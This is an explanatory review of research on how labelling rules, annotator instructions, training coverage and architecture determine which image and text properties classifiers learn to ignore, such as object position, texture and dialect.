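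Recordings from monkeys showed a similar trend. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, gave better estimates of position than activity in V4, an earlier stage. For simple striped patches, the order reversed, and a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gave better estimates than either.

One possible explanation for the reversal is that a probe can read the position of a mug on a crowded table only if the activations distinguish the mug from the plates, which random weights are unlikely to do. Training on categories produces detectors for parts of mugs, and where they respond shows where the mug is. A probe doesn't need such detectors to locate a striped patch on a plain background. This explanation also fits the finding by Graumann and colleagues that location became easier to read in later layers when the backgrounds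 were cluttered.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Texture was hard to read in untrained networks, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet training on shape or colour made it even harder to read. It may matter whether a network learns about the ignored property as a by-product of doing the task. Recognising a mug helps to locate it, whereas naming an object's colour requires little knowledge of its texture.

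For *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a 3D graphics engine to make 1.3 million images, each showing one object from 117 categories in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same images, some to report the object's category and others to report only its distance, its position in the picture or its rotation.

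Networks trained on different labels had very similar internal representations until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, they often differed no more than networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Probes could also recover an object's category from networks trained to predict only spatial properties, usually much better than from untrained networks.

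Hermann and Lampinen had found much larger differences, but they compared only upper layers, where networks trained on different properties resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. They also give a reason to be careful with overall similarity scores. When they trained a network to output both cues in the strings of digits, its representation looked almost the same as that of a network trained with a perfectly reliable easy cue, even though the first network had also learned the hard cue. Two of Xie and colleagues' networks could likewise score as similar yet differ in a property that accounts for little of the variation in their representations.

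Xie and colleagues avoid that problem in their test of position by using probes. They made a second set of images in which the camera always pointed straight at the object, which put every object in the centre. The category labels don't depend on position in either set, but position varies only in the original one. They trained networks on each set and tested all of them on images with objects in varied positions. For networks trained on categories, varying position during training made it easier to decode position from the middle layers and harder to decode it from the last two, the pooled activations and the output layer.

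This supports the earlier point that a rule to ignore position needs varied examples. It also suggests that a network may represent an ignored property in its intermediate layers and then remove part of it near the output. Xie and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs investigation.

Depth alone doesn't reconcile the experiments, because the 2016 work found that position became easier to read all the way up the network. But the experiments also made different comparisons, so both findings can be true of the same layer. The 2016 work followed a network from the start of its training, while Xie and colleagues compared networks trained on varied positions with networks trained on centred objects. If a probe for position on an upper layer scores 20% before training, 60% after training on centred objects and 50% after training on objects in varied positions (the numbers are invented),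 then training on categories has made position easier to read in both cases, but less so when position varied.

As in the toy mug classifier, a property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its answer. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that the top layers of deep networks contain units that respond to orientation but aren't selective for complex objects. A final layer could therefore give these units little weight when classifying objects.

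### Broad and narrow labels

Instructions also determine how finely to divide the classes. The difference between a lion and a gazelle doesn't affect the label if annotators label both "mammal", but it does if they use "lion" and "gazelle". Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, tested the effect of this choice. They trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet photographs from 30 narrow classes, which also fit into ten broad ones such as mammals, fruit and vehicles. Some networks trained on only one level of label, while others trained on one level and then the other.

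They measured the results on photographs from a different collection, using two methods. One was a linear probe on the last convolutional layer. The other averaged the activations for each class over the training images and assigned each new photograph to the class whose average was most similar to the photograph's own activations.

| Labels used in training | Broad class, linear probe | Narrow class, linear probe | Narrow class, class averages |
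|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Broad only | 93% | 80% | 66% |
| Narrow, then broad | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| Broad, then narrow | 93% | 86% | 81% |

The network was trained only on broad labels, which did not distinguish lions from gazelles, yet a probe on its activations identified the narrow class correctly 80% of the time. Each broad class contained three narrow ones, so the probe would have been right only about a third of the time if the network had kept only the broad class.

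Accuracy was 7 percentage points lower with broad labels than with narrow ones when measured by the linear probe, and 14 points lower when measured by comparison with class averages. Suppression would produce this pattern, because a probe can learn to weight the few activations that distinguish lions from gazelles, whereas a comparison with class averages uses all the activations and can miss small differences. But the experiment didn't include an untrained network, so it doesn't show whether training on "mammal" weakened the distinction or strengthened it less than narrow labels did. Learning to tell mammals from birds may well produce features that also help to separate one mammal from another.

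A team that has labelled its photographs "mammal" and later needs to know the species may still be able to recover much of the distinction by training a new final layer.

Ahn and colleagues found that the order of training mattered too. Networks trained on broad labels and then narrow ones coped best with visual noise and blur. But on a combined set of changes that included shifts, rotations and rescaling, they often did no better than networks trained only on narrow labels, so the study offers little evidence that broad labels teach a network to ignore position.

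Labels that never mentioned texture changed how much the networks used it. Ahn and colleagues gave objects the surface texture of other objects and checked whether each network's answer matched the shape or the texture. For narrow classes, the answers of networks trained on broad and then narrow labels matched the shape in 59% of the cases where they matched either, the highest share of any group. The answers of networks trained on a single level of label didn't match shape more often than texture.

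In a control experiment, Ahn and colleagues trained a network first on meaningless broad classes, which put flutes, lemons and lions together, and then on the real narrow labels. This network was at times about as robust as the one that had started with sensible groups, so it is doubtful that the meaning of the broad classes explains the benefit. Perhaps any coarse first stage helps, or perhaps some of the benefit comes from training in two stages.

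### Artificial images and older networks

Trifeature makes shape, colour and texture independent by design, which no collection of photographs does. In photographs, dozens of properties may predict a label to different degrees, so the experiments with matched pairs give only a rough idea of which ones a network will favour. Ahn and colleagues used photographs, but their networks had about a million parameters, compared with about 23 million in ResNet-50. Even the most robust of their networks lost about half its accuracy under changes that people would barely notice.

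Xie and colleagues' work is more recent and much larger, but it isn't a replication of Trifeature. It measured position instead of colour or texture, and its baseline was a network trained on centred objects instead of an untrained one. Position information fell in the last two layers, which agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's results for the upper layers. The networks were still convolutional, and the images still came from a graphics engine.

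The networks in these label experiments also started from random weights, whereas developers often start from a network already trained on a large collection of images. If networks tend to learn whichever property is easiest to detect at the start, that earlier training could change which one they use when shape and colour both predict the label. A network that already represents shape well might then learn the shape rule from images that would have taught an untrained network only colour.

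## Experiments on object position and other image changes

Biscione and Bowers (2021) found in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* that earlier training strongly affects whether a network ignores position. They trained networks on objects at one position and tested them on the same objects everywhere else. They shrank each item to 50×50 pixels and placed it halfway up the left edge of a black 224×224-pixel canvas for training. The items came from five collections with ten classes each, including handwritten digits, clothes and ShapeNet, a set of rendered 3D objects such as jars and benches. Because the test reused the training items, poor performance reflected the change in position rather than unfamiliar objects.

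The experiments covered seven convolutional networks, including two with modifications meant to help with shifts in object position. All seven scored at least 95% at the trained location. When they started from random weights, most were accurate only near that location, and AlexNet and VGG16, two older designs, were at chance over the canvas as a whole. Only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the collections. Pretraining on ImageNet improved every network. In a follow-up with 26 handwritten letters, VGG16 scored 84% across the canvas with this pretraining and about 5% without it, compared with 3.8% for guessing.

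Any sensible labelling instructions would call a jar a "jar" anywhere on the canvas, but that rule could not affect training without images that showed objects in different positions. The pretrained networks must have gained their advantage from ImageNet's photographs, its labels, or the way the photographs were cropped for training.

### Why sliding filters are not enough

Convolutional layers are equivariant, so the pattern of activations moves with the mug. For the network to be invariant, a later step has to produce the same result wherever that pattern is. In AlexNet and VGG16, the later layers are fully connected, with a separate weight for each activation at each position. If all the training mugs are on the left, only the weights for the left side are trained on mugs. A mug on the right then produces the same pattern, but the next layer can't detect it there.

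Global average pooling averages over the whole frame, so in principle its output doesn't depend on where the object is. When Biscione and Bowers added it to VGG16, the network scored 98% across the canvas without any pretraining. ResNet-50 did poorly even though it already ends in global average pooling. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which they suspect was caused by subsampling, where a layer skips some positions to save computation.

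Suppose a row of activations is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks part of a mug, and the next layer keeps only the first, third and fifth values. The 1 is kept. If the mug moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the next layer receives only zeros. Real activations are smoother than this, so a shift usually loses less information.

Even so, the effect on real photographs can be large. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, reported that a fixed one-pixel change altered the answers of then-modern networks about 30% of the time. They distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns similar to something in the training set. A network trained on mugs at many positions may have only partial invariance and still fail when an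 unfamiliar object is moved.

### Reading position from the edges

Pooling can also preserve information about position if filters respond differently near the edges of the image. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020), a network with one convolutional layer and pooling that kept only the strongest response in the image perfectly distinguished a patch in the top left corner from the same patch in the bottom right.

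For example, a filter five pixels wide might respond to a bright pixel two places to the left of its centre. If the bright pixel is near the left edge of the picture, the filter responds when its centre is two places further right. If the bright pixel is at the right edge, the filter's centre would have to be outside the picture, where a standard layer does not compute a response. The filter's strongest response is therefore 1 for the pixel on the left and 0 for the pixel on the right. Kayhan and van Gemert remove this difference by padding the picture with enough zeros that every part of the filter passes over every pixel.

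They then tested whether a network would use this information when the task didn't require it. Each image had a red block and a green block, and the class depended only on which block was further left. But in the training images, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. A standard network scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement and 8.4% when the two classes swapped heights. The network with extra padding scored 89.7% on both sets of images.

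Labelling instructions for this task could include "ignore height", and every training label would be consistent with that instruction. With the same images and labels, the padding alone determined whether the network could use height as a shortcut. Removing the shortcut also lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on images arranged like the training images. Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use position when position really distinguishes the classes.

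These edge effects reach far into the picture because each layer passes them further inwards. ResNet-18 could still tell the two corners apart when Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded the image with a black border 128 pixels wide, whereas no pixel in an ordinary ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Filters trained on ImageNet carried position information further from the edge than random filters did. In Biscione and Bowers's test, the same kind of training made networks recognise objects at more positions. The two results are compatible because a network can represent position without its answer depending on it.

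Extra padding did not solve the harder problem of large shifts. Biscione and Bowers tried it as one of two modifications on their larger canvas, and it improved VGG16 only slightly and only on some of the collections. Pretraining the modified network on ImageNet helped much more.

### Showing a class in many places

Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared how coverage and architecture affect translation invariance, using two training sets of 50,000 MNIST images each. One contained centred digits, and the other contained four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits. The measure was the distance between a network's outputs for a digit and for a shifted copy, divided by the typical distance between outputs for different classes. A value of 1 means that moving a digit changes the output as much as replacing it with a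 different digit typically does.

Every network trained on shifted digits was much more invariant than any network trained on centred ones. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more invariant than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Extra layers increased invariance only when the training digits were shifted. Both training sets followed the same labelling rule, and the shifted set had only a quarter as many distinct digits, so the varied positions probably explain the difference.

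Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet pretraining helps networks recognise objects in new positions because the usual procedure crops each photograph at random, which shifts the objects. They tested this by pretraining networks on their own simple datasets, with items placed all over the canvas. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes the key feature of this training as the fact that an item's category did not depend on its position. They then trained each network on another dataset with items at a single location. In most cases, the network recognised the new items far above chance elsewhere on the canvas, but pretraining on a simple dataset often failed to help with a more complex one.

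The second stage of training could also partly undo the first. Networks first learned ShapeNet objects at every position, with at least 95% accuracy in almost all cases. They were then trained further on the same collection, with objects only at the left edge, and their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.56%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network has already learned.

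Their measurements of internal representations support this explanation. They used a score equivalent to the one used by Bouchacourt and colleagues, where 1 means that a shift leaves the representation unchanged. Random networks almost always scored below 0.2. After pretraining on scattered items, the average score was 0.83 even on collections the networks had never seen, so the invariance extended to unfamiliar patterns. The score fell again after training at one location.

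No label in the second stage contradicted one in the first. Further training on centred mugs may therefore cause a pretrained network to lose some of its invariance, even if the labels are perfect. The loss could be smaller on real photographs, which vary more than single objects on a black canvas.

### Each class needs its own coverage

A classifier can fail to learn to ignore position even when its training images include objects at every position. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG16 on 18 letters, with two letters confined to each area. Afterwards, the network recognised each letter only in its own area. When it later learned digits in one place, it failed to recognise them elsewhere.

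In this arrangement, position helped to predict the label, since knowing the area narrowed 18 possible letters down to two. Another pair of experiments suggests that such a correlation can harm recognition more than a lack of examples at a position does. When Biscione and Bowers left the upper right quarter of the canvas empty during training, the network could partly recognise letters there. When they filled that quarter with the letters T to Z and kept A to S out of it, the network failed to recognise A to S there, presumably because a letter in that quarter was now evidence for T to Z.

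They also showed the network some letters everywhere and others only in the upper right quarter. They varied how many letters were in each group, but the network never became fully invariant to the position of the restricted letters. This agrees with Perin and Deny's theory, in which seeing one class in every pose doesn't help a network recognise another class in a pose missing from its training data.

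In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues found a similar problem when classes differed in size. They used handwritten Japanese characters and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. In one version of the data they rotated every image by a random angle, and in others they changed the background brightness or stroke thickness. None of these changes affected any label, so the networks could in principle have learned from the large classes that rotation was irrelevant and applied this to the small ones.

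To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities a network assigned to all the classes before and after a new transformation of a test image. For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. They repeated the experiment with 30 random choices of which characters were common or rare, so the small classes weren't simply the characters with difficult shapes.

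Zhou and colleagues also made a dataset in which every class had the same number of original characters, but the larger classes had more transformed versions of each. The pattern was the same, which suggests that it depends on the variety of transformations rather than the number of different characters. Showing the small classes more often during training narrowed the gap between small and large classes somewhat but did not close it. This oversampling repeats the few rotations that a small class already has, whereas their proposed generative method creates new variants.

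A single instruction to ignore the background for all classes may therefore affect a common class very differently from a rare one. It is less clear how far this holds for large pretrained networks, because Zhou and colleagues made these measurements on small networks trained only on the unbalanced data.

People can learn a category from feedback at one position and extend it to others. Jüttner and Rentschler (2008), in *Category learning induces position invariance of pattern recognition across the visual field*, taught volunteers to sort unfamiliar striped patterns into three categories. Each pattern appeared for a fifth of a second at a fixed place relative to where they were looking. Accuracy fell when the test moved to a new place, then recovered as training continued at the original place, although the volunteers received no feedback at the new one. But adults have seen objects move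 all their lives, so a pretrained network is a fairer comparison than one with random weights.

### Random cropping as a labelling rule

Developers can use random cropping to supply object positions missing from the training data, but every crop needs a label. The usual method, called random resized crop, selects a region of random shape and position covering 8% to 100% of the photograph's area, resizes it to a standard size, and gives it the photograph's original label. In effect, the developer has added a labelling rule that the original label applies to every crop, even if the object is no longer visible.

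Suppose a mug stands in the bottom left corner of a square photograph and takes up a fifth of its width and height. Slightly more than half of random square crops that keep half of the area will miss the mug completely, but the program will still label them "mug". If the mug is in the centre, every such crop contains all of it. Keeping the label after cropping is therefore safer for ImageNet, where objects tend to be near the centre, than for a collection with objects all over the frame. It can also conflict with labelling instructions about parts. If a cup counts as a mug only when it has a handle, a crop that cuts off the handle but keeps the label teaches the classifier to ignore the handle.

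Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different kinds of crop to examine the method's parts separately. They tested every version on ordinary centre crops.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre crop of fixed size (no augmentation) | 63.5% |
| Centre crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then a centre crop | 69.1% |
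| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

On average the rule is useful, even though it produces some wrong labels. Shifting alone accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, which is surprising if one expects a convolutional network's architecture to handle shifts already. But augmentation raised the invariance score for shifts only slightly, so some of the gain may have another cause, such as the fact that shifted images are harder to memorise.

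Crop size also matters. When Bouchacourt and colleagues sampled crops so that the average one kept only about 16% of the photograph, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the same as with no augmentation. They attribute this to objects appearing much larger in training than in testing. Smaller crops would presumably also miss the object more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The rule also suits some classes better than others. About 12% of classes had lower accuracy in networks trained with random resized crop than in networks trained without augmentation. For the class "cassette player", accuracy was 22 percentage points lower. Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for something the harmed classes had in common but found no clear pattern.

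Their comparison of trained and untrained networks gives further evidence about the architecture. Before training, ResNet-18 was equivariant to shifts but less invariant to them than the vision transformer. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts but less invariant to rotation and shear, a change that slants the picture.

Rotation and shear are probably the clearest cases in which labels don't predict which changes a classifier learns to ignore. A photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" whether someone tilts or shifts it, so if consistent labels were enough, training should have increased invariance to both changes. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that invariance tended to increase for the changes that best explained differences between photographs of the same class. Rotation was one of these changes for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no usual way up, but not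 for most classes. However, they estimated these differences with a trained network's similarity scores, so the estimates could reflect what that network had learned as well as what the photographs contain.

### Position sensitivity in current models

One-pixel shifts still affect much larger models than those Azulay and Weiss tested. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that such a shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as open-CLIP, which learns from captioned web images, and DINO-v2, which learns from images without labels. Networks designed to withstand shifts that wrap around from one edge to the other did better, but realistic one-pixel shifts, which bring new content into the frame, could still fool them 11% of the time.

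Architecture also affects how robust a classifier is to shifts in position. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested several vision transformers on realistic shifts and found that a version redesigned to avoid subsampling errors was consistently more robust than the standard ones. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that VGG16's ImageNet accuracy fell quickly as images moved away from the centre, while versions with global average pooling kept their accuracy over a wider area.

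*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) found that how much a vision transformer relies on position depends on how much position helps with the task. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and adds a position embedding to each, a set of numbers that identifies its place. Bruintjes and van Gemert measured how much these embeddings contributed to the answer. Without them, the network did better on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in which the relevant feature can be anywhere, but much worse on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Many SVHN pictures contain several digits, but the label names only the middle one, so the labelling rule makes position essential.

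Those two datasets differ in far more than their labelling rules. A controlled test placed CIFAR-10 pictures in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner, and others in a random one. Within a single network, position contributed more to the answers for the fixed-corner classes, so reliance on position can differ between classes here too.

Transformers pretrained on all of ImageNet relied on position about as much as ones trained from scratch on a ten-class subset. Augmentation that shifted the image content reduced this reliance, but it also reduced accuracy on the datasets where position was useful. In SVHN, where the label names the central digit, a large enough shift puts a different digit in the centre and makes the label wrong.

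Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, add another possible source of sensitivity. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of activations, and a language model processes these together with the question. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked models whether any of them matched a caption. For each of 10,000 captions, they moved the matching picture through all nine cells.

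Every model's accuracy varied with the cell the picture was in. It ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-1.6, from 68.0% to 76.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 80.0% to 84.2% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the newer Qwen model was more sensitive to position. Gemma3n did best with the picture in the centre and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with it in a corner, so a shared preference for centred objects is unlikely to explain the variation. The correct answer was always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% in every cell. The results show that position affects the answers, but accuracy on this test is a poor measure of how well the models recognise pictures.

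Zhu and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity to position comes from the language model. Each element of the model's sequence can draw only on earlier elements, so the model processes the start of the picture without information from the rest. They also found that the picture's position hardly changed how well the vision encoder's output matched the caption. But they tested the picture alone on a white background, which is easier than a grid with eight other pictures, so the encoder could still contribute to the problem in crowded scenes.

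The order in which models describe objects also depends on position. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) showed seven models two objects side by side and found that the open-source ones tended to describe the left-hand object first. A model trained further on Arabic, which is written from right to left, did the same, so reading direction is probably not the main cause. Another possible cause is that the annotators who wrote the training descriptions usually described the left-hand object first. Testing this would require collecting descriptions of the same pictures under instructions that specify a different order.

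## Experiments that change what annotators are asked

In the Trifeature experiments, a program assigned the labels, so they followed the rule exactly. When people do the labelling, written instructions can affect a classifier only if they change how annotators label. Several research groups have tested whether they do by giving the same photographs or tweets to different sets of annotators and varying the question, the screen layout or the background information.

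### Judging a fact and judging a rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in clothing or high sugar content in a meal. They gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

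One group of annotators marked each of the three features as present or absent, without knowing that a rule existed. Balagopalan and colleagues counted a violation if an annotator marked any feature as present. Another group read the rule, decided whether the photograph or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. Twenty people in each group labelled each item. Since the rule prohibited only the three features, both procedures should have produced the same labels.

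But the share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 20 for meals and dogs. Zewe reports 8% for the dress code and 20% for the dogs in *Study*, an MIT News article about the work. On average, the factual questions produced more violations than the question about the rule. The gap was usually wider for items on which annotators disagreed. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of all photographs and 63% of the contentious ones.

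Annotators who answer only the factual questions can't consider where someone will wear the clothes, or what will happen to that person if the answer is yes. To test whether the setting explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues asked another group the factual questions but told them, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule, so the missing setting doesn't explain the gap. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference on average.

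The consequences of the answer are a more likely explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether something breaks a rule give the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation seems worse than a mistake in describing a photograph. Balagopalan told Zewe that they had not tested the cause.

If they are right, the two questions may lead annotators to apply different cutoffs to the same property. Suppose one group calls a skirt short if it is under 50 centimetres, while the other finds a violation only if it is under 45. To reproduce either set of labels, a classifier needs to detect length and can ignore colour. Changing the question would then have changed the labels but not the properties they depend on.

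Balagopalan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, on the comments. They tested both on new items labelled by people who had judged whether the rule was broken. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate than models trained on such judgements, and more likely to report a violation where the annotators had found none. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. On the comments, replacing factual labels with judgements improved ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model, though results on the comments varied considerably.

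A shift in the cutoff could produce all of this. A model that has learned to classify a 48-centimetre skirt as short will flag a violation where people who know the rule would not. Its accuracy on their labels falls, even though it hasn't learned to ignore any property.

The task format might also explain part of the gap. The factual group answered three yes-or-no questions, while the other group answered one and then selected reasons from a list. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking for the judgement before the facts and asking for it after, but this doesn't show what would happen if both groups answered the same number of questions.

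### The same definitions on different screens

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, changed only the layout of the task. They asked 917 annotators in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each layout. All the annotators read the same definitions and example tweets and could return to the definitions at any time.

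| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

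The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, even though the definition of hate speech was the same throughout. This 6.7-point gap is not much smaller than some of those Balagopalan and colleagues found when they changed the question itself, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

Annotators assigned each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They could select both, but some may have chosen one and moved on. Seeing the labels together may also have made them think harder about the difference. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they assigned a label more often if it came in the first round, perhaps because they were tired or bored by the second. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They suspect that most teams use the single screen, because it takes the fewest clicks.

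They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, on the labels from each layout. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When they compared each tweet's most common hate-speech label between pairs of layouts, alpha was 0.48 to 0.60. Alpha between the models' predictions on 750 new tweets was higher, at 0.75 to 0.84. For offensive language, it was 0.63 to 0.74 for the labels and 0.68 to 0.90 for the predictions.

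The models probably agreed more because training averaged out some of the annotators' individual mistakes. It's hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement came from the layout, because two groups using identical screens would also disagree somewhat, and Kern and colleagues didn't run any layout with two independent groups.

Models did no better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels than on labels collected with other layouts. They should have done better if each layout had led annotators to apply a different idea of hate speech. This could mean that layout mainly changes how readily and carefully annotators choose a label, without changing which tweets seem more hateful than others. But each model was trained on only 2,250 different tweets, which may be too few to reveal a subtler difference.

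The layout used for the test labels often mattered more than the one used for training. For instance, models scored lower on offensive language when the test labels came from the single-screen layout. A model's reported accuracy can therefore depend on which layout annotators used to label the test set, even if the model and the tweets stay the same.

### Telling annotators about the writer

Annotators who label a tweet usually see only its words, so the instructions don't need to tell them to disregard the writer's background. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied how this affects the labelling of tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders consider offensive are harmless.

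Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the original labels of the collection from which Kern and colleagues later took their tweets. It marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white writers. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and the equivalent "I saw him yesterday" a score below 10%. Comparing two sentences with the same meaning directly tests whether a classifier ignores dialect, but Sap and colleagues' illustration used only a couple of phrases.

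New annotators then labelled 1,351 tweets. A control group saw only the text. Another group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, which a program had estimated from its words, and a third saw the writer's likely race, based on that dialect. Each tweet received five labels in each condition.

Annotators who were shown neither the dialect nor the writer's likely race answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could be offensive to anyone, compared with 33.1% for those shown the dialect and 30.1% for those shown the likely race. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, annotators answered "yes" 26.9% of the time with neither piece of information and 18.0% of the time with the likely race. Showing only the dialect had no significant effect on answers to this question.

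The background information came with an explanation that certain words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them. That explanation is close to a new labelling rule, so the experiment doesn't show what the information alone would have done. Sap and colleagues also mention that some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The experiment shows why a rule such as "ignore dialect" is ambiguous. Annotators who judge only the words will give a tweet the same label whoever wrote it, but they may give different labels to two tweets that mean the same thing in different dialects. To label those two tweets alike, annotators have to take into account that a word can mean different things in the two dialects. Labels can't ignore dialect in both senses, so a team has to choose one.

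Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels. Such a classifier might have learned to treat equivalent sentences in the two dialects more similarly, but that would also depend on whether the tweets contained enough examples of the relevant words in both dialects. A classifier given only the text would have to infer the dialect from the other words in the tweet.

### Examples and longer explanations

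A rule can also fail because annotators don't absorb it. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* reports an experiment in which 864 annotators outlined surgical instruments in 14,040 images. One group received a short text, another received a longer text that added detailed descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, and a third received the longer text with example pictures, some of them showing rare cases.

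The longer text made no significant difference to the quality of the outlines. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, in which an outline did not overlap the instrument at all, by a median of 34% across the five companies that supplied the annotators. All five companies improved, mostly on difficult images with poor lighting or overlapping objects. Once annotators had found the instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the accuracy of their outlines.

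These results matter for rules about which properties to disregard, because such rules often concern difficult images. An instruction to label an instrument regardless of the lighting may have little effect if annotators can't picture a badly lit instrument. The experiment did not test short text with pictures, so the pictures may help only when combined with the longer text. Who did the labelling mattered even more than the pictures. Under the same conditions, the odds of a severe error were about a tenth as high for professionals as for workers on Mechanical Turk.

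Examples in the instructions can bias the data when annotators write it themselves. For many collections of questions about a text, annotators read instructions with a few example questions and then write their own. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 such collections and identified the most common word pattern in each set of instructions. On average, 73% of the example questions followed that pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions in the finished collection. In one collection about how long events last, every example in the instructions began with "how long", as did 88% of the questions annotators wrote.

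"How long" could simply be the natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of their questions when the instructions included examples and in 38% when they did not. In a task about identifying who or what a word refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The sample was small, but the differences were large. The participants also used fewer distinct patterns after reading examples.

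In this case the instructions change the range of question wordings in the data rather than the labels of existing examples. Parmar and colleagues tested the effect on models by training them only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partly correct answers. On DROP, a collection of questions that require arithmetic with facts from a text, the model scored 75.7 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. After training on the full collection, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, respectively.

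The full collection was also larger, but size can't easily explain why the score rose only on questions without the pattern, so coverage is the more likely reason. The comparison doesn't isolate invariance to wording, though, because questions with different wording may also require different kinds of reasoning or answers.

After training on the full training sets of six other collections, the smaller version of the language model T5 scored on average about 10% lower on questions without the dominant pattern, and the larger version scored about 3% lower. Another model, BART, had a gap of about 10% at both sizes, so using a larger model doesn't reliably remove the problem.

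Whether examples help or harm therefore depends on what annotators produce. The surgical annotators could outline only what was already in the image, and pictures of rare cases helped them recognise what they saw. People who write new questions can copy the examples, so the dataset may be as narrow as the examples in its instructions.

### Separating the effect of instructions from noise

Interviews suggest that unclear instructions are also a problem in commercial work. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts on software that helps vehicles detect their surroundings. They identified 18 recurring types of annotation problem, including ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance and annotators who did not know what the labels were for. One expert described uncertainty over whether a pedestrian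 on a scooter counted as relevant. Another said that a team can't write explicit guidelines for situations it has not foreseen. The interviews record the problems practitioners notice but can't measure how often each one occurs or how much it changes a model.

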